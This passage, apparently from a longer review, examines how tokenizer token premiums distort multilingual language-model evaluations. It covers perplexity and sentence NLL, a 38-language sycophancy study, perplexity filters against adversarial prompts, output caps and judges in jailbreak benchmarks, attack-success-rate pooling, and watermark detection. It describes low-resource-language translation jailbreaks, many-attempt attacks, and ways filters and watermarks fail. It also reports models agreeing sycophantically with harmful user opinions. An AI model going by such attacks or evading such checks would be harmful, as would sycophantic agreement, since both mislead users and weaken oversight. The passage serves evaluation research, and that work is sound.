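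The same thing happens with BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model. English makes up 31.3% of its training data, Chinese 18.3%, Arabic less than 1% and Russian almost none. Perplexity nevertheless ranks Russian first of the four. Bits per byte and bits per character both rank Chinese last, because Chinese needs few characters for the same content. Only sentence NLL reproduces the order of the training shares. A model's ability need not follow its training shares exactly, but Russian is very unlikely to be BLOOM's best language with so little of it in the training data.

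Sentence NLL needs a fairly large sample. In a comparison of English and German, rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. A safety test with 100 prompts would be too small for this kind of comparison. Sentence NLL rankings also varied more between test collections than the other measures' rankings did. The researchers count this as a strength, arguing that the other rankings are stable mainly because text lengths are. They are probably right, but the variation still means that a ranking from news text may not hold for harmful requests.

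### What an untrained model reveals

Sentence NLL has no divisor, but it is not entirely independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, examine measures of this kind with models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly the same probability, $1/V$, to each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. Every token then costs the same, and the total for a text of $N$ tokens is

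$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{V} = N \log V$$

The total therefore rises in proportion to the token count. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token adds 11.5 to the NLL. The English greeting, with 27 tokens, has an NLL of 311, and the Hindi one, with 90 tokens, has an NLL of 1,036. The ratio is 3.33, the same as the token premium. The model is equally bad at predicting both languages, but sentence NLL makes it look more than three times worse at Hindi.

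Per-token NLL is the correct measure here, since it equals $\log V$ in both languages. The premium therefore inflates only sentence NLL when a model has learned nothing, and deflates only perplexity when a model knows both languages equally well. A real model in a low-resource language lies somewhere between these cases. GPT-2 is already far from untrained in Russian. Its sentence NLL is 249, while an untrained model with the same vocabulary of about 50,000 would have a sentence NLL of about 1,200 on the same text.

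This weakens the claim in *Apples to Apples?* that any remaining bias in sentence NLL comes from the languages themselves and not from engineering choices. In an untrained model, the bias comes entirely from the tokenizer. The practical recommendation still holds because people test trained models, but it is weakest for the languages a model has learned least well, which are often those with the highest premiums.

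Bits per byte is often described as independent of the tokenizer, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for that reason. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it fails the same test. They trained a separate tokenizer for each language and computed an untrained model's score at many vocabulary sizes. With a vocabulary of about a million tokens, the untrained model scores 3.93 bits per byte on English and 1.96 on Russian, so it appears to be twice as good at Russian.

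They also prove that no measure can avoid the problem completely. Their theorem concerns three properties that a fair measure ought to have:

- With a given tokenizer, the true distribution of text gets a better expected score than any other prediction.
- If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however their tokenizers split the text.
- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

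The proof takes two tokenizers whose untrained models, A and B, make different predictions, and text that follows A's distribution exactly. A third model, C, uses A's tokenizer but makes the same predictions as B. By the first property, A must score better than C, because A matches the text's distribution and C does not. By the second property, C must score the same as B. A therefore scores better than B, which contradicts the third property.

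Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. The same is true of sentence NLL, because the two differ only by a constant factor on a fixed text. Per-token NLL lacks both the second and the third. The theorem applies to different tokenizers on the same text, whereas a comparison between languages usually involves one tokenizer and different texts, so it doesn't show that sentence NLL is a poor choice for comparing languages. It does show that none of these measures is neutral in every respect, so testers have to choose one based on what they want to know. Sentence NLL on parallel text measures how improbable the content is under the model and its tokenizer together.

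### When the wording changes the ranking

Parallel text holds the meaning constant, but a model assigns probabilities to particular wordings. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) tested whether the choice of wording matters, using English news sentences that each had four German versions. Two were independent human translations, and the other two reworded those translations as heavily as possible. The researchers trained small models on European Parliament debates and compared each English sentence's score with the four German scores. If the English score was above all four or below all four, the choice of German version did not affect which language scored higher.

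The English sentence's per-token NLL fell between the lowest and highest of the four German scores for 47% of the sentences when each language had its own model, and for 51% when the languages shared one. This would happen 60% of the time if the five scores were in random order, so the ranking for a single sentence is not much better than random.

Averages over the whole collection were steadier. The four German sets had average per-token NLLs between 6.43 and 6.64, all below the English 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then made two new sets from the German versions, one with the lowest-scoring version of each sentence and one with the highest-scoring. These sets averaged 5.89 and 7.23, so German looked easier than English with the first and harder with the second. This is a worst case, because nobody who chose translations without looking at the scores would end up with such a set.

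*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases often differ in meaning. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge, while "Can you play chess?" might be about whether there is a board. The researchers repeated the test with only the two independent translations. English had a lower sentence NLL than German even when they took the easier translation of every sentence, but the order by perplexity sometimes depended on the translation. They concede that adding the paraphrases could put German below English. Poelman and de Lhoneux's published consistency rates don't settle this, because they cover per-token NLL, bits per character and a measure based on token ranks, but not sentence NLL.

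Wording is probably a bigger problem in safety testing than in news translation, because a model can decline a request in many ways. A test that scores one fixed refusal depends on how likely the model is to use those exact words. If a translator chooses a stiff phrase in Lao and a natural one in Spanish, that difference affects the comparison regardless of the tokenizer.

### A sycophancy test in 38 languages

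*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on such scores to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The researchers tested six openly available models from 2024 and 2025 with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They wrote prompts on 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, in which a user states an opinion and invites agreement. Each prompt came with two fixed answers, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. There were 150 prompts per topic in each of 38 languages, or 188,100 choices per model.

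The models did not write anything. For each answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the researchers divided the answer's total log-probability by its token count:

$$\text{mean log-probability} = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

The model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer had the higher mean. This method was chosen because models often write ungrammatical text in low-resource languages, and a judge may not be able to tell agreement from confusion. It removes both the judge and the token cap from the test, but it makes the score depend on the token count.

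The prompts and answers were machine translations. Two people fluent in each language rated the translations and gave the same rating 90% of the time, but this doesn't show how many translations they approved.

The researchers sorted the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and 5 zero-shot languages. They call the last group zero-shot because its languages (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia) are almost absent from instruction training. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agreeing answer had the higher mean, and the gap in percentage points between the high-resource and zero-shot groups.

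| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 |

The gap was about as large on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones (19.8 and 18.2 points for Qwen). On safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models exceeded 70%.

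Shah and colleagues attribute much of this to fertility, the number of tokens per word. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, languages with higher fertility also had higher sycophancy rates. The researchers propose that fragmented words give the model a poorer representation of the request, so the refusals it learned in training don't take effect. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had almost no penalty in the low-resource group, which is largely Indian languages. The researchers credit both these models' tokenizers, which are suited to Indian scripts, and their training data. They describe the pattern as causal evidence, but a correlation cannot separate the effects of the two.

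Shah and colleagues measure fertility as tokens per space-separated word, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words. A "word" counted this way can be a whole phrase, so its token count is high even with a good tokenizer. This affects three of the five languages in the zero-shot group.

A more basic difficulty is that a model that understands neither answer will choose based on accidents of wording, so over many prompts its rate may well end up near 50%. All six models had rates of 20% to 37% in the high-resource languages. In the zero-shot languages, three were still below 50% and the other three were 5 to 7 points above it. Incomprehension could therefore explain a good part of the gap, even if the models were no more inclined to agree in the zero-shot languages.

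Incomprehension alone is a poor explanation for rates above 70%, because such rates require the agreeing answer to have a consistent advantage. Real sycophancy would give it one, but the wording might too. In the study's English examples, the agreeing answers begin with "Yes" and tend to repeat more of the user's own phrases. In the tax example, the agreeing answer repeats the user's references to theft, offshore shell companies and "smart people". Models can easily predict the rest of a phrase that has already appeared, even in a language they hardly know. Where the tokenizer splits such a phrase into many pieces, the answer gains many easily predicted tokens, which raise its mean.

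### Could the averaging produce the gap?

An invented example shows how the choice of average could matter. Suppose the agreeing answer has a total log-probability of −30 and the disagreeing answer has −36, and these totals stay fixed however the tokenizer splits the answers.

| Tokens (agreeing, disagreeing) | Mean, agreeing | Mean, disagreeing | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 | −1.50 | −1.20 | disagreeing |
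| 60, 70 | −0.50 | −0.51 | agreeing |
| 60, 90 | −0.50 | −0.40 | disagreeing |

The result changes from disagreement in the first row to agreement in the second, although the probability of each whole answer is the same in both rows. A study using this method would record sycophancy in only one of the two languages.

The third row shows the limits of the effect. There the tokenizer splits both answers three times as finely as in the first row, and disagreement still wins. In general, the agreeing answer has the higher mean when

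$$\frac{N_{\text{disagree}}}{N_{\text{agree}}} < \frac{36}{30} = 1.2$$

so only the ratio of the two token counts matters. A high token premium that applies equally to both answers cancels out. To produce an artefact, the tokenizer must lengthen one answer proportionally more than the other, as it might if one contained more numbers or English terms that stay whole. To produce a gap of 11 to 36 points, it must also do this in the same direction for a large share of the prompts. That is possible if the answers follow similar patterns, for example if most agreeing answers open in the same way, but it is not something to assume.

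The example therefore shows that an artefact is possible, not that one has occurred. Schaeffer and Koyejo give some reason to expect a modest effect. They studied 49 released models on multiple-choice tests and split the negative log-probability of the correct answer into two parts: one for giving any of the listed options, and one for choosing the correct option among them. In all sixteen combinations of model set, benchmark and scoring method, changing the tokenizer moved the first part more than the second. A forced choice depends only on the second part. However, the tests were in English and scored by totals, so they may not be a good guide to Khmer answers scored by means.

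Using totals would remove this artefact but introduce a bias toward short answers, because each additional token can only lower a total. Biderman and colleagues point out that comparing totals often just selects the shortest answer. With an untrained model, the shortest answer always has the highest total, because every token lowers the total by the same amount. In the invented example, the agreeing answer has the highest total in all three rows, perhaps only because it is short. Comparing means from an untrained model gives an exact tie, which would count as disagreement under Shah and colleagues' rule.

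Biderman and colleagues describe two other options. The first divides each total by the answer's length in bytes. Bytes are a bad unit for comparing Hindi with English, but here both answers are in the same language and normally the same script, so that objection mostly disappears. The tokenizer then cannot affect the divisor. The second option measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the answer:

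$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the answer's probability without the user's prompt. If an answer is cheap simply because it is short or uses common words, both terms reflect this and it largely cancels. An advantage from repeating the user's phrases would remain, since those words become probable only once the prompt is there.

Shah and colleagues released their code and data, and the weights of all six models are public, so other researchers could rescore the answers with modest effort. If the gaps stayed about the same under totals, per-byte averages and the prompt-based score, the token average could not be causing them. If they shrank sharply when bytes replaced tokens, the published rates would be partly a measurement effect. If they shrank only with the prompt-based score, the wording of the fixed answers would be the likely cause. None of these results would show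 what the models do when they write their own responses, because a forced choice records a preference even from a model that would answer a Lao prompt with something irrelevant.

### Perplexity filters

Developers can also use perplexity to filter suspicious prompts in live systems. Some attacks on language models use automated search to produce strings that look like gibberish to people. These strings are very improbable as text, so a developer can block every incoming prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

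*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English, so none of those requests triggered it. The filter caught all the strings that the automated search had produced. A second version computed the perplexity of ten tokens at a time to catch short pieces of gibberish inside long normal prompts. But the filter also wrongly flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, averaged over the models tested.

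Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that a perplexity threshold worked very well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks in readable language. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which have high perplexity even when harmless.

Text in another language can also have an unusual perplexity for innocent reasons, but the direction is hard to predict. A model that knows little of a language predicts it badly, which raises the total and therefore the perplexity. Fine splitting spreads that total over more tokens, which lowers the perplexity. These invented figures show both effects on translations of the same prompt:

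| Prompt | Sentence NLL | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 30 | 55 |
| Unfamiliar language, little splitting | 240 | 40 | 403 |
| Unfamiliar language, heavy splitting | 240 | 120 | 7 |

With a threshold of 200, the filter would block the second prompt and pass the third, although the model is equally bad at predicting both. Under the equation given earlier, a language has a higher perplexity than English if the ratio of the totals exceeds the token premium, which makes more false alarms likely. If the premium is larger, false alarms should be rarer, but the filter may miss strings it is meant to catch.

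On FLORES-200, GPT-2's average perplexity was 49.8 for English and between 9.5 and 32.8 for Russian, Arabic and Chinese. In all three, splitting the text into more tokens lowered perplexity more than the model's unfamiliarity with the language raised it. A filter that used GPT-2 with a threshold suited to English would therefore rarely flag ordinary Russian. With a newer tokenizer that had a much lower premium for Russian, and a model that still knew the language badly, the filter could flag ordinary Russian too often. Updating a tokenizer to make token counts more equal across languages can thus change what a filter flags, even if the threshold stays the same.

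The ten-token version also covers less text in some languages than in others. In English, ten tokens cover several words, which is enough to distinguish a sentence from gibberish, but in a language that the tokenizer splits into single bytes, they may cover only three or four characters. The filter then scores a fragment of a word, and one rare letter can make up a large part of the score.

The false-alarm rate of one in ten was measured on AlpacaEval's English instructions, so it cannot be assumed for other languages. In *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, replacing GPT-Neo with the more English-centred GPT-2 to compute perplexity raised the false-positive rate by 6.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell especially on multilingual texts, but the 6.1-point rise is an overall figure for a different task, so it does not show what a prompt filter's false-alarm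 rate would be in Hindi or Amharic. A developer could measure that rate by running ordinary prompts in each language through the filter.

Such a filter can also affect other safety scores. If testers count a blocked prompt as a refusal, a filter with many false alarms in one language will make the system look safer in that language. Users would in fact get fewer harmful responses, but also fewer useful ones, and the model behind the filter would be no better at recognising harm.

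## Fixed token limits in safety tests

Most safety tests score written responses, so token counts affect the results mainly through length limits. Depending on the judge, such a limit can make a language that needs more tokens for the same text look safer or less safe.

### What fits into 512 tokens

For a language with premium $P_A$, a cap of $K$ tokens allows as much content as $K / P_A$ tokens of English. At a premium of 4, a 512-token cap allows as much content as 128 tokens of English. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-4o's tokenizer, using premiums that Arimbur et al. and Churchill and Skiena measured on FLORES-200. The last column assumes that an English sentence in FLORES-200 is about 25 tokens long.

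| Language | Premium | Room under a 512-token cap, in English tokens | In news sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 512 | 20 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 326 | 13 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 298 | 12 |
| Amharic | 5.9 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Shan | 8.1 | 63 | 2.5 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 37 | 1.5 |

A cap has no effect on a response that would have ended before reaching it. A harmful detail that comes after the equivalent of 100 English tokens fits under the cap in Bengali but not in Amharic.

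The effect of a fixed token limit also depends on the model. Câmara found token premiums for Chinese relative to English ranging from 0.84 with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer to 1.85 with that of Pythia, an older open model. The same limit therefore fits more Chinese text than English with DeepSeek-V3, but little more than half as much with Pythia.

All this assumes that the model replies in the language of the request. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of attacks in 18 languages, caps replies at 512 tokens in every language but also accepts replies in English. Those replies can hold as much text as they would for an English request. If a model often switches to English for Yoruba requests but not for Hindi ones, the premium alone will overstate how much the cap restricts its replies to the Yoruba requests.

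### Refusal judges and content judges

HarmBench found that response length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, using judges that search the response for stock refusal phrases. This effect is surprisingly large, since most refusals come in the first sentence. The likely reason is that some come late. Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a longer response begins with exactly the same text as a shorter one. The additional text can introduce a refusal phrase but can't remove one. If the judge counts every response without such a phrase as a successful attack, raising the cap can only lower the success rate.

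With phrase matching, a tight cap makes a high-premium language look less safe. The size of the effect depends on how often refusal phrases appear late in a response. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that about 80% of harmful responses in its tests also contained refusal wording such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal and unethical". A model judge that classifies the response as a whole should be less sensitive to a single phrase.

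Judges that require harmful content are biased in the opposite direction. One widely used set of scoring instructions, StrongREJECT, asks the judge whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the combined score as

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

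and count anything above 0.5 as a success. An answer with 4 for both qualities scores 0.75. If the cap cuts it off before the details and its specificity drops to 2, the score is exactly 0.5 and the attack has failed, so the language looks safer.

HarmBench's classifier lies somewhere between the two. Its criteria exclude vague or very short answers but accept any clear attempt, even one with errors, so a truncated answer can still count. Mazeika and colleagues chose a limit of 512 tokens so that the attack success rate would settle, but they tested this with English requests. In a language with a token premium of 4, a 512-token response has only as much content as 128 tokens of English, and at that length the rate may not have settled.

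The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate far more than the token cap. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, tested three small models on them, and translated the responses back into English. Phrase matching counted 144 of the 150 combinations of model and request as successes (96.0%), while a judge with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). Two of the models, including Vicuna, had only 2,048 tokens for request and response together, so truncation may have affected some responses. But the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, and a higher cap wouldn't have turned those deflections into answers.

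The bias from output caps is thus derived rather than measured. Mazeika and colleagues varied the cap only for English requests, and Ifebi and colleagues kept it constant across languages. A fairly simple way to measure the bias would be to rerun the same requests with a much higher cap and count how many labels change in each language.

### When users face the same limit

One can object that none of this is a distortion. Companies limit responses and conversations in tokens, so a person who writes in Amharic does get a shorter answer, harmful or otherwise, and a test under the service's own limits describes what its users receive. Ahia and colleagues ran into a 4,096-token limit on ChatGPT and a 1,000-token limit on Hugging Face's free service for BLOOMZ, although BLOOMZ's design allowed longer texts.

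This is a good argument for a cap copied from a real service, but it doesn't justify 512 tokens, which Mazeika and colleagues picked for statistical reasons. Users can also ask a model to continue, which a test of single responses doesn't allow. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can set their own response limit. An unadjusted test may therefore accurately measure the harm that one product delivers in Amharic but mismeasure how readily the model complies in Amharic compared with English.

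### Judges, reasoning and long conversations

Judges also have input limits, and they usually use a different tokenizer from the model under test. A Hindi response of 512 tokens in OpenAI's newer tokenizer, o200k, is about 1,560 tokens in the older cl100k, because Hindi's premium is 1.57 in o200k and 4.78 in cl100k, while the English counts are nearly equal. A judge with the older tokenizer and a window of 1,024 tokens would receive at most two thirds of the response. The missing text may include harmful details or, if the software cuts from the beginning, the request itself. Large models now accept far more text than a single response contains, so this mainly affects small classifiers and long conversations. Translating responses into English before judging them, as Ifebi and colleagues do, largely avoids the problem.

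Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers often limit the length of this reasoning too. *TextSeal* (2026), a study of how to mark AI-generated text, allowed 2,000 tokens of reasoning within a total of 4,096 for questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. This limit allows less reasoning for Hindi questions than for English ones if the model reasons in Hindi, but the same amount if it reasons in English. If the reasoning uses up the whole limit, the model gives no answer and the judge has nothing harmful to find.

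Unlike an output cap, a reasoning budget can change the answer itself. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) measured this for mathematics in eleven languages by giving models only part of their written reasoning. On competition problems, accuracy typically stayed low until most of the reasoning was available, and high-resource languages generally gained earlier and more steadily. These tests removed the same share of reasoning in every language, but a fixed token budget would remove a larger share in high-premium languages, which should widen the gap.

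It is unclear whether a tight token limit makes a model's answers more or less harmful. In *The Cost of Thinking*, harmful answers came with longer reasoning than harmless ones. A tight limit might therefore prevent some harmful answers, or it might stop the model before it recognises that a request is harmful. The longer reasoning could also simply come from working out a detailed answer. The study did not compare languages.

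At a premium of 4, conversations also reach the model's token limit after about a quarter as many exchanges. If the software then drops the oldest text, the model could become less safe because it loses the developer's safety instructions, or an attack could fail because the attacker's earlier messages are gone. These are conjectures, but a test with many turns could record when conversations in each language reach the limit.

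Costs quoted in tokens can mislead in a similar way. Ahia and colleagues paid up to four times as much for summarisation in Telugu and Amharic as in English, counting both prompts and responses. Now suppose a tester gives an attacker a fixed token budget that pays for 90 attempts in English, each with a 1% chance of success. By the formula in Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of at least one success is

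$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{90} \approx 60\%$$

At a premium of 4, the same budget covers only 22 attempts, and the chance of success falls to 20%. The model is no harder to attack per attempt, but an attacker with that budget would succeed less often, so the lower figure is correct for a fixed budget.

### Limits in characters

Limiting characters instead of tokens creates a different bias, which is clearest in Chinese. Chinese needs about 0.93 times as many bytes as English to express the same content, and most Chinese characters take three bytes, so it needs about a third as many characters. A character limit therefore gives a Chinese response room for roughly three times as much content. If the judge requires detailed content to count a response as harmful, this would make Chinese look less safe, whereas a token limit would make it look safer if its token premium is above 1.

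A minimum length has the opposite effect. Ifebi and colleagues discard responses under 20 characters as incoherent. "Sorry, I can't help with that." has 30 characters and passes, but a Chinese equivalent, "抱歉，我无法提供帮助。", has 11 and is discarded. Discarding refusals raises the attack success rate among the responses that remain. This can't have mattered much in *Minionese*, where nearly all responses passed the coherence checks, but a model that gives short refusals could get a noticeably worse score in Chinese.

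### Memorisation tests

Some tests check whether a model can reproduce its training text, which may include private or copyrighted material. The tester gives the model the first tokens of a passage and compares its continuation with the tokens that actually follow. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen et al., 2025) applied such tests to multilingual models in 95 languages, with up to 50,000 passages per language.

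If the continuation has a fixed number of tokens, a model has less text to reproduce in a high-premium language. A model that gets each English token right with probability 0.95 reproduces a 50-token English continuation about 8% of the time. In a language with a premium of 4, 50 tokens hold as much content as 12.5 English ones, so if the model does equally well on the same amount of content, it succeeds about 53% of the time. But the opening passage also holds less text, which gives the model less context and should lower the rate. This arithmetic doesn't determine which effect is larger.

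Luo and colleagues also scored the total log-probability of the correct continuation. The bias is clearer in this score because fine splitting produces easily predicted tokens, which raise the total for a fixed window. For one model, memorisation correlated with the amount of training text at −0.13 for exact reproduction and −0.36 for the probability score, so languages with less training text tended to look slightly more memorised. Fine splitting of low-resource languages is one possible explanation for the stronger correlation with the probability score, though both correlations are weak. Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to relationships between languages, saying that among similar languages, those with fewer training tokens tend to show more memorisation.

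### Watermark detectors

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a developer recognise text from its own model. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, and the software makes green tokens more likely as the model writes. The detector counts them. With $T$ tokens, of which $T_g$ are green, and an expected green share $\gamma$ in ordinary text, *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) gives the score as

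$$z = \frac{T_g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

At a constant share of green tokens, the score grows with the square root of the token count. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a paragraph of 100 English tokens, 60 of them green, has a score of 2. In a language with a premium of 4, the same paragraph has 400 tokens, and if 60% of them are green, the score is 4. Splitting the text more finely would then make the watermark easier to detect.

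But the watermark can only influence tokens where the model has a real choice, and it has almost no choice in the first bytes of a split Hindi letter. Suppose 300 of the 400 tokens are such bytes and are green half the time, by chance, while the other 100 are green 60% of the time. That gives 210 green tokens and a score of 1, half the English score. So the token count alone doesn't determine whether a language's score rises or falls.

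*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarking methods with three models in eleven languages, limiting every text to between 100 and 200 tokens. It also checked how well tokens per sentence predicted the detection rate. For the method described above, in models without instruction training, tokens per sentence explained under 2% of the variation, while how reliably the model stayed in the requested language explained 60%.

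Tokens per sentence explained 83% of the variation in detection rates for a different method, EXPEdit, but the rates in those models were all between 94.6% and 100%, so there was very little variation to explain. The relationship disappeared in instruction-trained models. None of the eleven languages had premiums like those of Amharic or Shan, where a tokenizer effect would be easiest to find.

The tokenizer seems to matter more for the quality of watermarked text. Tokens per sentence explained 39% of the variation in one quality measure for the green-token method. Nemecek and colleagues reason that watermarking intervenes more often in a sentence with more tokens, so the damage accumulates. A comparison that reports only detection rates would not show this loss of quality.

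Other studies also find differences between languages at similar token counts. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) compared only texts of 400 to 600 tokens, to avoid confusing the effects of length and language. Watermarking still reduced text quality more in Spanish, French and Russian than in English for the same strength of detection. This comparison controls for the number of tokens but not content, since 500 Russian tokens usually convey less than 500 English ones. *MirrorMark* (2026) used 200-token texts in three languages and found that a detection threshold set on English did not carry over exactly to Chinese.

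*TextSeal* reports its lowest detection rate, 51%, in Japanese and attributes this to Chinese, Japanese and Korean scripts leaving the model less choice per token. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because Chinese was one of the two languages with the strongest detection.

Some watermarks don't involve tokens. They replace characters in finished text with look-alikes or insert invisible ones. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such watermarks across 40 language varieties. After ordinary copying and pasting, which can strip out the invisible characters, a detector needed about 2 characters of English or Persian but 93 of Lao. The gap comes from Unicode, which has many look-alikes for Latin letters and few for Lao ones. Researchers who found weak detection of token-based watermarks in Lao might easily have attributed it to the tokenizer.

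## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is a share of requests. A tester sends a model $n$ harmful requests, collects up to $K$ responses to each, and has a judge label the responses. Nguyen and colleagues write the usual rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\big]$$

where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 if at least one response to the request succeeds.

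Suppose a tester collects five responses to each of ten requests, and the judge labels five of the 50 responses as successes. The ASR is 10% if all five belong to the same request and 50% if they belong to five different requests, although the model wrote the same number of harmful responses in both cases.

The formula for attack success rate (ASR) doesn't include response length, so a high token premium doesn't automatically bias ASR the way it biases perplexity. If the number of attempts is fixed, the premium can affect ASR only through the model's behaviour, the token cap or the judge.

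### Attempts and pooled languages

An ASR usually rises with the number of attempts, but the rate for single attempts doesn't determine by how much. In the earlier example, 90 independent attempts with a 1% chance each gave a 60% chance of at least one success. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the rise can be much smaller. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the ASR is 1% after both one attempt and 90.

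Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, with 50 harmful requests in plain English. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a judge with the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers also read the responses informally and estimated an ASR of about 42%.

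Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 13B scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first attack was given 392 responses per request and the second was given one. If each of 392 independent attempts had only a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which attack is more effective. It lacks what the researchers call conceptual coherence, because the first rate estimates the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the second estimates the probability that a single attempt does.

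Pooling languages has the same effect as adding attempts. Suppose a tester translates each request into four languages and counts a success if the attack works in any of them. If the chance is 20% in each language and the results are independent, the pooled rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^4 \approx 59\%$$

The pooled rate depends heavily on how much the successful requests overlap between languages. With four languages at 20% each, it is 20% if the same requests succeed in every language and 80% if no request succeeds in more than one. The best-known figure for low-resource languages, the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023, is a pooled rate. A fair English baseline for four pooled languages would allow four attempts per request.

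Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as successes. If its errors are independent, after 50 attempts per request it would record a success for 39.5% of the requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusted ASRs for such errors by multiplying each by the share of the judge's "success" labels that were correct. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that relies on many attempts, fell from the highest ASR to the lowest.

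### One attack, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran their translation test as part of a comparison of eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. For each request, they counted the best result across the four languages. The table gives pooled rates for the three models.

| | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, best of four languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
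| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain English, no attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. The third judge labeled fewer answers harmful for translation than for plain English, even though translation had four chances per request.

Much of the disagreement comes from deflections, including the 31 Vicuna responses that only translated the request back into English. When asked for a letter making false accusations, for instance, the model returned a one-sentence description of such a letter. This response contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a successful attack. The StrongREJECT judge is instructed to treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal, so the two methods score the same misunderstanding in opposite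 ways.

The third judge comes closest to measuring useful help with a harmful task, but nobody checked its labels against human labels in this experiment, and the researchers ran it only once. The third judge found 56 successes for the fictional scenario where the classifier found none, so it isn't simply the strictest.

Other multilingual studies specify how to score deflections only in the judge's instructions, where a reader can easily miss it. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judge to consider incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers safe, so a model that writes only nonsense in Hindi would be scored as completely safe in Hindi. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, has a separate label for ambiguous responses.

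### TukaBench and its three outcomes

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. It labels a response "jailbroken" if it substantially does what the harmful request asks, "refused" if it explicitly declines, and "deflected" if it does neither. The ASR is the share of jailbroken responses.

The harmful requests come in three main sets. The first is a direct translation of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, an established English collection. The second adapts the same 100 requests to African settings. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote 343 new requests in English, which native speakers then localised for each language. Human translators corrected machine translations of all three sets. Each model gave one response per request, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

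The next table shows how the rates change from English to the African languages. The African figures leave out isiXhosa, for which some results are missing.

| Model | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
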